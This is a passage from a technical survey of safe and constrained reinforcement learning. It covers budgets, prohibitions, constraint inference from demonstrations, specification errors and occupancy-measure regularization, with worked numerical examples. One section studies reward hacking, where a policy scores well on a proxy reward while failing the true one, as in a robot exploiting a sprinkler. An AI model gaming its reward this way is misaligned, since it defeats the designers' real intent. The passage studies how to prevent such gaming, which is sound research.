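This penalizes each additional unit of cost more than the last, so the best response can lie between the two extremes. In the running example with η = 1, the agent chooses "risky at once" for eight rounds and a mixture in the ninth. It then settles on the optimal mixture, with a cost of exactly 0.081.

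The quadratic term depends on the expected cost of the whole policy, so each round is no longer an ordinary decision problem, but Müller and colleagues show that the agent can still find a good solution by solving a series of ordinary ones. For processes with a fixed number of steps, they prove that the total excess over K episodes grows roughly like √K, even when episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. The fraction of episodes with an excess above any fixed size therefore shrinks towards zero as K grows.

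The agent must start with a strictly feasible policy and know a lower bound on the margin by which that policy satisfies the constraints. It first follows this policy to learn about the transitions, and it must do so for longer when the margin is smaller. Müller and colleagues give the example of a racing car that can begin with a slow policy that stays well inside the track.

### When safer behaviour leaves less to learn from

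A table of barrier values keeps every unsafe pair the agent has found, but a neural network that estimates safety needs a continuing supply of examples of violations, and a safer policy produces fewer of them. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. Their network estimates E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps before the first violation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the relative error of a sampled estimate rises as the policy becomes safer.

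For example, suppose a policy has the same probability of a violation at every step and γ = 0.9. With 100 simulated runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 6 percent of the true value if this probability is 0.1, and about 72 percent if it is 0.001. But the absolute error falls from about 0.03 to 0.007. That could be accurate enough for an agent that only checks whether the estimate is below a fixed threshold, as Yang and colleagues' algorithm does. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that safer policies lead to worse decisions.

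The experiments are better evidence. Yang and colleagues add a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main one. When more than 95 percent of sampled states appear safe, the second policy collects half of the data, without increasing the total. The algorithm reweights those samples to correct for the difference between the policies.

They compared nine algorithms on 14 Safety Gymnasium environments, including navigation tasks and walking robots with speed limits. Their training curves cover two million steps with five random seeds. Averaged over all the environments, the algorithm with the second policy had the fewest steps per episode that violated a constraint. Its average return and that of the same algorithm without the second policy were the two highest, and they were nearly equal.

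Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1 percent of the stored data in nearly all the environments, and the cost still rose sharply at times near the end of training. The second policy raised the share of violations about tenfold in most environments. With it, the network's errors also clustered more tightly around zero in the four environments where Yang and colleagues measured them. Costs stayed close to zero, though not exactly zero.

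This method deliberately increases exposure to violations, but a robot learning in the real world needs to reduce it. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where extra violations do no damage.

### Steering around a forbidden region

Neural networks add another difficulty, even when the agent knows exactly which states to avoid. A safe policy may need to switch actions abruptly between nearby states, but most networks compute continuous functions, so a small change in the state produces only a small change in the action.

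Suppose a car drives forward at a fixed speed towards an obstacle 2 metres wide, and can move up to 1 metre sideways for each metre forward. At a distance of 2 metres, every sideways position is viable, since even a car on the centre line can move 2 metres to either side. But a car 1.5 metres to the left or right of the centre line can only pass on that side.

Under a smooth steering policy, the car's position when it reaches the obstacle depends continuously on where it started. As the starting point moves from left to right, the final position moves from one side of the obstacle to the other and passes through every point in between, so some starting points lead to a collision. If moving the starting point by 1 metre changes the final position by at most 10 metres, a strip of starting points at least 20 centimetres wide leads to a collision. A steeper policy narrows the strip but cannot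 remove it.

This need for an abrupt switch is called *policy bifurcation*. The agent can handle it by choosing between two manoeuvres, "pass left" and "pass right". The choice can change suddenly even if the network's scores for the two manoeuvres change smoothly. Picking one at random and keeping to it is also safe, but averaging their steering angles sends a car on the centre line straight into the obstacle.

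A perfect safety filter would also prevent the collision, but it would have to make the abrupt switch itself. If a collision only reduced the reward by a fixed amount, a narrow strip of bad starting points would have little effect on the expected return, but if collisions are prohibited, the strip makes the policy unsafe however narrow it is.

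## Can an observer tell a forbidden action from an unattractive one?

An agent can avoid many harmful trials by watching an expert who already knows what to avoid, but it can't always tell why the expert avoids an action. Suppose the expert in the running example always stays safe. (F,stop) may be prohibited, or nothing may be prohibited and the risky action may give this expert a return of only 5, half the return from staying safe. The expert behaves identically in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by watching for longer.

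### Changing the task

A different task can distinguish the two explanations, because an optimal expert will use dull if its reward is above 1 but won't use a prohibited risky action at any reward. An observer who knows the rewards needs only one well-chosen task. If the reward is 1 for safe and more than 10 for risky, an optimal expert who still plays safe must be obeying a constraint. The original reward of 15 for risky already meets this condition.

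Suppose the observer does not know the original reward and can only add a bonus to the risky action. If the expert takes the action after some bonus, the action is not forbidden. An expert who refuses a bonus of b either is forbidden to take the action or gets at most 10 − b from it without the bonus. No finite series of refusals therefore proves that the action is forbidden, unless the observer knows a lower bound on the reward.

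With a positive budget of 0.081, the expert chooses the risky action with probability 1/91 at each step in A once that action's reward exceeds 10. Raising the reward further doesn't change this probability. An observer has about a one in three chance of seeing no risky action in 100 choices, so a short demonstration can make a budget look like a prohibition.

### The constraint that best explains a demonstration

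*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, while *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers a constraint, usually with the reward already known. An early method, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), searches for trajectories with higher reward that the demonstrator could have followed but did not. Each must break the unknown constraint somewhere, and the demonstrated trajectories must not. Many constraints usually meet both conditions, so an observer also needs a way to rank them.

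Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that the observer knows the transitions and the reward, and that the demonstrator follows a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With a constraint C and β absorbed into the reward, the probability of N demonstrations is

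Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all the trajectories that C permits. The numerator does not depend on C. The best constraint therefore makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything the demonstrator did. In other words, it removes the trajectories that the demonstrator was most likely to follow but never did.

If the observer may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best choice is always to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time:

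1. Compute how likely a trajectory is to include each state, action or other feature under the current constraints.
2. Forbid the likeliest one that appears in no demonstration, along with any action that now leads to a dead end.
3. Stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures fit by comparing the predicted distribution of trajectories with the observed one. At every stage, the chosen constraints remove at least 63 percent as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

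As a simple case, suppose the demonstrator in the running example chooses among "always safe", "always dull" and "risky at once", with β = 1, and the observer sees "always safe".

| Constraint | Probability of "always safe" if risky pays 15 | Probability if risky pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0067 | 0.987 |
| Risky forbidden | 0.9933 | 0.993 |
| Risky and dull forbidden | 1 | 1 |

When the reward for risky is 15, forbidding it improves the fit by about 5, and forbidding dull as well adds only 0.007. With a threshold of 0.1, the method therefore forbids only risky. When the reward for risky is 5, forbidding it improves the fit by only 0.007, so the method does not forbid it, even if it is actually prohibited.

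Scobee and Sastry found a similar omission in their first experiment. From 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9 × 9 grid, their method correctly inferred constraints of all three kinds, on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because the goal was to the right and an agent would hardly ever have chosen that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method fitted the data closely but inferred many false constraints.

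In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first estimated a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells as forbidden, along with three cells outside it. Once it had forbidden those obstacle cells, paths were already unlikely to cross the remaining ones.

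This method is fairly permissive, since it forbids an action only if doing so would explain enough of the behaviour. That is risky if a later task gives a higher reward for a forbidden action that was previously unattractive. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

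Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume an optimal expert and look for the smallest set of costs that explains its policy. They compare each unused action with the expert's policy. In the running example, dull yields 0.5 less reward, which is enough to explain why the expert avoids it, while risky yields 5 more and so must break the constraint. If the budget is positive, such a gain also implies, by complementary slackness, that the expert has used the whole budget.

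In an informal passage, Yue and colleagues also claim that a different route with the same return as the expert's must break the constraint. This does not follow, because an expert can choose either of two equally good routes. Their formal result requires a strictly positive gain, which avoids the error. When the observer has to estimate the transitions and the expert's policy, small gains are the hardest to detect. The paper's error bound grows as the smallest nonzero gain or loss shrinks.

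### Which rewards fit a constrained expert

The observer may instead know the constraints and want to learn the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise every reward for which a given occupancy measure x is optimal. If the objective has no entropy bonus, these are the rewards of the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s') + Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) − g(s,a)

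V(s) can take any value. Each λ_i is nonnegative, and is zero unless x uses all of budget i. Each g(s,a) is also nonnegative, and is zero for every state-action pair that x visits. The terms in V, called *potential shaping*, change every policy's return by the same amount, so they don't affect which policy is best.

In the running example, suppose the observer knows every reward except the one for risky.

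| Known constraint on (F,stop) | Observed behaviour | Possible rewards for risky |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always safe | At most 10 |
| Budget of 0.081 | Always safe | At most 10 |
| Budget of 0.081 | Risky with probability 1/91 in A | At least 10 |
| Prohibition | Always safe | Any |

An observer can infer that an action is unattractive if the expert leaves a positive budget for it unused. But when the action is prohibited, the observer can't infer how much reward it would bring, because λ can be large enough to offset any reward.

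An entropy bonus usually makes rewards easier to identify, because the expert then gives every action a positive probability and g is zero everywhere. Without constraints, the reward must equal α ln π(a|s) plus a shaping term, where α is the temperature. With a binding budget, the reward also depends on the unknown λ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. With α = 1, the expert would choose the better action with probability 0.88, but a constraint limits that probability to 0.75. An observer who ignores the constraint infers a reward difference of ln 3, about 1.1, instead of 2. An observer who accounts for the constraint can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

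### When an inferred reward transfers

A reward that explains the expert's behaviour may still lead to the wrong behaviour when the transitions change. Suppose an observer of the running example infers rewards of 6 for risky and 10 for (T,onward), instead of 15 and 0. The 10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and every policy has the same return as before. If the transitions change so that risky leads directly to Z, an agent with the inferred reward gets only 6 from risky and chooses the safe action instead. Under the true reward, with no constraint, risky is still worth 15.

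Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward gives the right policy for all nearby transition probabilities and all budgets only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. Their theorem covers objectives with an entropy bonus or a similar term that makes the optimal policy unique. Without further assumptions, behaviour in a single process with more than one state cannot determine the reward up to a constant. Restricting the reward to combinations of known features can remove the ambiguity, as long as no nonzero combination is a potential-shaping term, a safety cost or a mixture of the two.

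They tested this on a grid with 36 cells and two constrained regions, using the exact occupancy measure of an expert. They then removed the constraints and compared policies based on the inferred rewards with the new optimal policy. The table gives the loss in return, multiplied by 1 − γ and including the entropy bonus.

| Inference method | Rewards possible only in boundary cells | Rewards possible in any cell |
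|---|---|---|
| With the constraints | Less than 10⁻¹² | 0.0017 |
| Ignoring the constraints | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Only the restriction to boundary cells met the condition for exact identification. Ignoring the constraints did far more damage, because the inferred reward had to include penalties for places the expert was not allowed to visit often, and those penalties remained after the constraints were removed.

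Imitating the expert in the original process takes less data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a number of demonstrations proportional to ln(d)/ε² is enough to come within ε of the expert's return, where d is the number of reward features. This bound does not guarantee transfer to other processes.

Experts who pursue the same reward under different transitions can reveal more about it, because a shaping term that fits one process may not fit another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies when such experts determine the reward closely enough for approximate transfer. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which transitions to request demonstrations for. They first cycle through all the available transitions, then select those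 that most reduce their uncertainty about the reward. Their guarantee covers transfer to any transitions, at a rate that does not depend on how many are available for demonstrations. Both papers concern experts without safety constraints.

### Where the inferred constraint ends up

Inferred constraints can also fail when the transitions change. In the running example, forbidding any one of risky, T or F removes the same trajectories, so Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is the same for all three. Yue and colleagues' formula for a prohibition puts the cost on (A,risky), where the expert gave up a gain, even though the harm occurs at (F,stop).

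*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraints inferred from experts generally approximate the set of all unviable states, not just the failure states. This makes planning easier because the agent doesn't have to work out which states lead to failure.

But a state's viability depends on the transitions. If T gains a reliable brake, a prohibition on (F,stop) allows a return of about 78.9, but a constraint on (A,risky) carried over from the old process keeps the return at 10. Carrying over the old constraint can also be dangerous, because a constraint on risky does not prevent harm if dull now sometimes leads to F. The paper suggests learning constraints from features that do not depend on the transitions.

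Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an observer could simplify learning by putting the inferred constraint into the reward. They study when the resulting policy remains nearly optimal in a new environment, and report a trade-off between simpler learning and transfer.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

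*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from experts who have different known rewards but obey the same constraint. Suppose one expert in the running example takes the safe action under the original rewards, and another takes the dull action in a task where it has a reward of 1.2. The second demonstration shows that the dull action is permitted, while the first still shows that something prevents the expert from taking the risky action.

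The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for each task under its current estimate of the cost function, then changes that estimate so that those policies have a higher cost than the experts' policies. With one task, this can lead to a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do, especially if an entropy bonus makes the learner try every action. With more tasks, the experts visit more states, which the constraint must also permit.

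The algorithm does not have to recover the true cost function. For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the guesses gives a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is at most slightly less safe, provided the true cost is among the functions the algorithm considers. For new tasks from the same distribution, the number of training tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with 1/ε². This guarantee covers average safety across tasks, so the policy for a particular task may still be unsafe.

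Kim and colleagues also give a condition for identifying the true cost uniquely, up to scale. There must be as many distinct experts as state-action pairs, and each expert must use the whole allowance. But the flow equations make unique identification impossible in general, because different costs can have the same total under every policy. The costs at (F,stop) and (A,risky) are an example, and no number of demonstrations in that process could separate them. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too demanding a goal.

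In the main multi-task test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost. A neural network trained on one task inferred false walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts' returns and safety.

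An observer who can choose the tasks may need fewer of them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that picks start and goal positions so that the shortest safe path is likely to run along the edge of the forbidden region. This makes forbidden places attractive, so the expert's detour shows where the boundary lies.

### Safe sets when the rewards are unknown

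*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers constraints from demonstrations that are safe but not necessarily optimal, without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. Budgets are linear in the occupancy measure, so any weighted average of safe occupancy measures is also safe. The method therefore permits every weighted average of the demonstrations' occupancy measures (their *convex hull*) and forbids everything else.

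This is the most conservative of the three methods, but no set larger than the hull is certain to be safe. Lindner and colleagues show that for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

In the running example with (F,stop) prohibited, demonstrations of "always safe" and "always dull" are enough to recover every permitted policy. With a budget of 0.081, the safe set has four corners, so more demonstrations are needed. If the observer has seen every corner except the one that mixes dull with risky, then in a new task where dull gives a reward of 1 and safe gives 0.5, the best policy in the hull of the observed corners is "always dull". Its return is 10, while the missing corner would give 10.5.

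If the demonstrators are optimal and the new task comes from the same distribution as theirs, this loss disappears with enough demonstrations, because the observer eventually sees every corner that matters. With four corners, it takes 349 demonstrations to guarantee that the probability of any loss is at most 5 percent, and the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

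Lindner and colleagues also show why the observer should not replace the budget with one penalty shared by all tasks. The mixed policy is optimal with a penalty of 6.17 when the risky action's reward is 15, but the penalty must be about 12.3 when the reward is 20, so no single penalty explains both experts' behavior. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the shared constraint a different multiplier in each task.

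In tests on 10 × 10 grids with limits on visits to ten cells, the convex hull method always produced safe policies across 100 random seeds. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not always do so, even though one of them was given the demonstrators' rewards. Copying the best demonstrated policy worked equally well until the transitions changed, when it became unsafe. The convex hull method stayed safe because it limits how often the agent visits each cell and computes a new policy to meet those limits.

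Kim and colleagues object that the method only replays earlier behaviour and may do badly on new tasks. This criticism is fair when the hull consists of full occupancy measures, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull and every corner is a demonstration. But if the costs are linear in a few features, such as speed or distance from other cars, the hull can use those features instead. Any policy whose feature totals lie in the hull is then safe, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

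Lindner and colleagues tested this with a simulated car at a junction. The demonstrations included only left and right turns, but the car learned to drive straight ahead safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy in the safe set, and the car stopped before the junction.

Two 2026 papers propose less cautious ways to use demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume known rewards and balance caution against following high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, then estimates a reward for each group and a set of prohibitions that all groups share.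 However, if demonstrators in every group dislike an action, their demonstrations look the same as if it were forbidden.

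## How should a designer divide a specification between rewards and constraints?

A penalty in the reward is enough if the designer knows how much return justifies a unit of harm, but a limit that must hold regardless of return belongs in a constraint. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home care robot. Its reward favours quickly reminding a person to take medication, helping with the shower and making breakfast. Its constraints are the household's norms: breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. A single reward that balances these tasks and norms would be hard to get right.

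The designer must still choose a form for each constraint, and the forms permit different behaviour.

| Requirement | What the designer supplies | What remains permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pairs | A list of pairs | Anything that never uses them |
| Expected budget | A cost for each pair, a discount factor and a limit | Costly visits, including heavy damage in a few runs |
| Probability limit over a whole run | A set of unsafe states, a run length and a probability | Any amount of harm in the permitted share of runs |
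| Budget on every run | A cost for each pair and a limit | Harm up to the limit, even if it occurs in every run |
| Temporal-logic rule | Labels for states, a formula and a minimum probability | Any run that satisfies the formula, and violations in the remaining share |

### Converting one form into another

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven numerical forms of constraint. Four allow some bad runs because they limit only an expected cost or a probability of harm. The other three limit the total cost of a run or the cost at each step, and must hold with probability one. The limit at each step can vary, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues expect the stricter forms to be safer but to earn less reward.

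Designers often need to convert one form of constraint into another, because widely used software libraries mostly handle expected budgets and budgets on every run. One safe conversion replaces a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state with the same limit on the expected undiscounted number of visits. Every run that enters an unsafe state has at least one visit, so the probability can't exceed the expected count. In the running example the two are equal, because no run visits F twice. If each accident kept the process in F for ten steps, a limit of 0.1 on the expected count would allow accidents in only 1 percent of runs, instead of 10 percent.

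Wachi and colleagues also claim that a budget on expected total cost is a special case of limits on the expected cost at each step. Their proof sets each step's limit to the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so a designer cannot set these limits in advance. With a budget of 0.081 in the running example, one permitted policy takes the risky action at time 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays safe. Another stays safe for 22 steps and then takes the risky action. Any fixed step limits that permit both also permit a third policy, which takes the risky action at time 0 with probability 0.1 and, if it does not, takes it at time 22. The third policy's expected cost is about 0.153, nearly twice the budget. To prevent this, the agent has to track its remaining budget from step to step.

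### Rules about the order of events

A cost on the original state-action pairs cannot capture a requirement about the order of events. Suppose F is harmless but the dull action is an inspection that must come before the risky action. A stationary policy that sometimes takes the risky action in A might do so before the inspection, so the best stationary policy that satisfies the rule always takes the safe action and earns 10. A policy that depends on whether the inspection has happened can take the dull action once and then the risky one, which earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.

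Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". An automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, tracks how far a run has satisfied the rule. The designer adds the automaton's state to the state of the process. In this example the automaton only has to record whether an inspection has happened. The rule then becomes a prohibition on playing risky in A before the inspection.

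*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies agents given two ω-regular rules, which are rules about infinite runs that finite automata can check. The agent should satisfy one rule as often as possible and must satisfy the other with at least a given probability. In one example, the agent should reach a target and avoid unsafe states. One action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The other achieves the combined goal more often but leads to an unsafe state 40 percent of the time. The optimal policy always takes the riskier action if a single formula combines the target and safety. If the designer instead requires 90 percent safety as a separate constraint, the policy takes that action with probability 1/4, which keeps the chance of reaching an unsafe state at 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

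With one such constraint, Wagner and colleagues prove that some mixture of two stationary policies is always optimal. The agent may have to pick one of the two at random at the start and keep to it. If the rule must hold with probability one, no mixture is needed, so the contrast between prohibitions and positive budgets also applies to rules without a discounted cost. Their learning algorithm estimates the transitions from data and solves a linear program. It converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but no general guarantee is possible for a finite amount of data, because none exists even without the constraint.

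Makarova and Abbas express norms in a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A norm might require the agent to reach a goal with probability at least 0.5 while avoiding a pit. They note that in engineering, such thresholds often come from studies of component failure rates. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm and changes the action in one state at a time to raise the return. It may stop at a policy that no single change improves, even if a better one exists. It also considers only deterministic policies, which rules out randomized solutions like the one with probability 1/4 above.

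The proof that these changes preserve the norm has a gap. The algorithm tests an action as if the agent would take it once and then return to the old policy, but it makes the change permanent. Suppose the running example requires the agent to reach Z with probability at least 0.5, the only reward is 1 per step in A, and the initial policy is "risky at once". An agent that plays safe once and then risky still reaches Z, so the algorithm accepts the safe action. But the new policy plays safe on every visit to A and never reaches Z. Recomputing the probability under the new policy before accepting the change would catch the error.

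The experiments used two processes, one with four states and one with six. On the larger one, the algorithm got stuck at inferior policies unless it sometimes changed actions at random. When the norm required reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting.

### Specifying how often something may happen

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) used constraints to specify how video game characters behave. In their Arena environment, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and having energy left 99 percent of the time.

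They first tried to obtain this behaviour with penalties. For each requirement they tested seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each combination took a training run of three million steps, followed by 1,000 test episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
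| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

This shows how quickly the search for suitable weights becomes computationally demanding, although a finer grid might have found some. For a budget, even the right weights may not be enough, because of the ties described earlier.

Roy and colleagues instead propose an *indicator cost*, which is 1 when a specified behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected total, divided by the total number of visits, is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour. The designer can therefore state the limit as a percentage, without first training an unconstrained agent to learn what costs are typical. In the discounted form used here, a share p corresponds to a budget of p/(1−γ), so a limit of 1 percent on F in the running example is a budget of 0.1. In practice, Roy and colleagues average over all the steps in a batch without discounting.

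To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the zeros and ones. A requirement to look at the marker at least 90 percent of the time becomes a 10 percent limit on the time spent not looking at it. Using a constraint avoids a side effect of putting bonuses and penalties in the reward, where a bonus can encourage the agent to prolong an episode and a penalty can encourage it to end one early.

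During training, each requirement has its own Lagrange multiplier. A behaviour that takes a long time to learn can drive its multiplier very high and destabilise training, so Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers and the weight of the main reward to add up to 1. This leaves almost no weight for the task when many requirements are unmet, so they add a constraint that requires success at the task. In their conference slides, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, the main reward uses this constraint's multiplier as its weight until the agent meets the other requirements. Roy and colleagues compared agents with and without this addition in the Arena, and also used a second game environment, OpenWorld.

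Limiting the share of time works for a behaviour such as looking at a marker, but it fails for a single catastrophic event for the same reason a long-run average does. If each run lasts at least 100 steps, "risky at once" causes an accident in every run and still satisfies a 1 percent limit on F. The designer can instead limit the share of runs that contain an accident.

### Three specification errors

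Even a well-chosen form does not help if the costs or the states are wrong. Each error below comes from changing one feature of the running example.

Suppose A has an additional action, "detour", which yields 14 and leads through a different state to the same kind of accident. The designer has prohibited (F,stop) but overlooked the detour. The optimal policy now takes the detour, so the prohibition has lowered the return from 15 to 14 without preventing the accident. If the detour yielded only 9, the agent would always play safe and the omission would stay hidden until the rewards changed. A penalty at F would fail in the same way. To close the gap, the designer can attach the cost to the damage itself, if a sensor can detect it, instead of listing the places where damage might occur. A list of permitted behaviours, like the convex hull of Lindner and colleagues, would also exclude the detour,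 but it would exclude harmless behaviours that no demonstrator has shown too.

A second error is to leave a relevant fact out of the state. Suppose F is crowded in half of all runs and empty in the other half, and entering it causes harm only when it is crowded. If the state records whether there is a crowd, the designer can prohibit the risky action in crowded runs and allow it in the others. The best policy then earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 and never causes harm. If the agent has no information about the crowd, the same state-action pair is safe in some runs and harmful in others. Prohibiting it gives a return of 10. A budget of 0.081 allows 0.2 discounted uses and raises the return to 11, but half of those uses fall in crowded runs. Changing the budget or the penalty cannot separate the two cases, because the state lacks the information that distinguishes them.

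A prohibition can also leave no feasible policy. Suppose each use of safe or dull has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the process to T. Every policy then has some chance of reaching F, so none satisfies the prohibition, although "always safe" is still a sensible choice. A learning algorithm that adjusts a multiplier would keep raising it, because the expected cost never reaches zero. The lowest attainable expected cost is about 10 × 0.81 × 10⁻⁶, or 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. The designer can compute this minimum with a linear program before training and set the budget slightly above it.

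Setting the budget exactly at the minimum could sacrifice a lot of reward. If dull were even slightly less likely than safe to lead to T, the agent would always play dull, as in the earlier example of wear on a machine. Requirements can also conflict with each other. If a designer prohibits F and also requires the agent to reach Z, no policy can satisfy both requirements, because the only route to Z passes through F.

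### Staying close to a trusted policy

Sometimes the designer has written the wrong reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, call the written reward a proxy for an unknown true reward. *Reward hacking* is when a policy does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. They object that using constraints only replaces the difficulty of designing the reward with that of designing the constraints. The three errors above support this objection, but Roy and colleagues' experiments suggest that a percentage can still be easier to choose than a penalty weight.

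Laidlaw and colleagues ask the designer for a trusted policy, which may perform modestly but does not exploit the proxy. The agent then maximises the proxy while staying close to that policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state the agent visits. If the new policy always takes an action to which the trusted policy gives probability p, the divergence in that state is ln(1/p). Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty to keep a trained model close to the original.

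Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, adding up the absolute differences between the two policies' visits to each state or state-action pair. Suppose the trusted policy in the running example chooses the safe and dull actions with probability 0.4995 each and the risky action with probability 0.001. The following table gives the distance of two other policies from it, omitting the paper's factor of 1−γ.

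| Policy | Action-level divergence | Difference in state visits | Difference in pair visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 6.94 | 0.18 | 10.1 |
| Risky at once | 6.91 | 17.8 | 19.8 |

By the action-level measure, causing the accident is a slightly smaller change than always playing safe. "Risky at once" differs from the trusted policy in a single decision, which adds ln 1000 ≈ 6.91. Every state visited after that has only one action, so the two policies agree and the divergence stops growing. "Always safe" adds only 0.69 per visit to A, but it makes ten discounted visits. The occupancy measure also includes the consequences of the risky action, because the process then spends its remaining visits in T, F and Z instead of A.

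This protects the true reward because policies with similar occupancy measures have similar returns. If x and y are the occupancy measures of the two policies, their returns differ by Σ (x(s,a) − y(s,a)) r(s,a). For any true rewards between 0 and 1, this difference is at most half of Σ |x(s,a) − y(s,a)|, because both measures have the same total. If the designer compares only visits to states, the guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone.

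Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action-level divergence offers no comparable guarantee in general. They construct processes where a policy with an arbitrarily small average divergence per step can lose almost all the return, while reaching the optimal policy requires an arbitrarily large divergence. This worst case needs a long horizon. With γ = 0.99, a single decision that adds 6.91 to the discounted total adds only 0.069 to the average. If K is the discounted total instead, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(K/2), so a small enough limit on the total still prevents a large loss of reward.

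In one example, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but the proxy also gives a high reward for reaching a sprinkler. Under the action-level measure, the policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the trusted policy than the desired policy is. Under the occupancy measure, the desired policy is closer, because it and the trusted policy both spend most of their time watering.

For larger problems, Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output to estimate the distance. This method achieved a higher true reward than action-level regularisation in all their test environments. The distance between occupancy measures also predicted reward hacking better. Keeping the agent far from a policy known to hack the reward also worked when there was no trusted policy.

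A limit on occupancy distance restricts risky actions without prohibiting them. If the trusted policy is "always safe" and the limit on the difference in pair visits is 0.5, out of a maximum of 20, the agent may still use the risky action 0.025 times. The same limit lets it move only 0.25 visits from safe to dull, even if dull is harmless and has a higher true reward. The designer also has to know how bad an outcome could be. If an accident could cause a loss 1,000 times as large as the assumed range of rewards, the same protection needs a limit 1,000 times smaller.

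### A budget for each response of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a constrained decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token. One model scores how well the finished response performs the task, while another assigns a nonnegative safety cost to the text as it grows.

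One method for language models, which follows Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget z to the state and makes the task cost infinite once z reaches zero. If this new problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy provably keeps every response within the budget with probability one. The proof also covers planning with the model's internal activations instead of the text, provided that these activations determine the costs and transitions exactly. It assumes that the costs are bounded and satisfy continuity conditions.

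As written, the method cannot express a prohibition. A prohibition needs a budget of zero, but then z starts at 0 and the cost is infinite before the first token. Making the cost infinite only when z is negative, as Sootla and colleagues do, would fix this.

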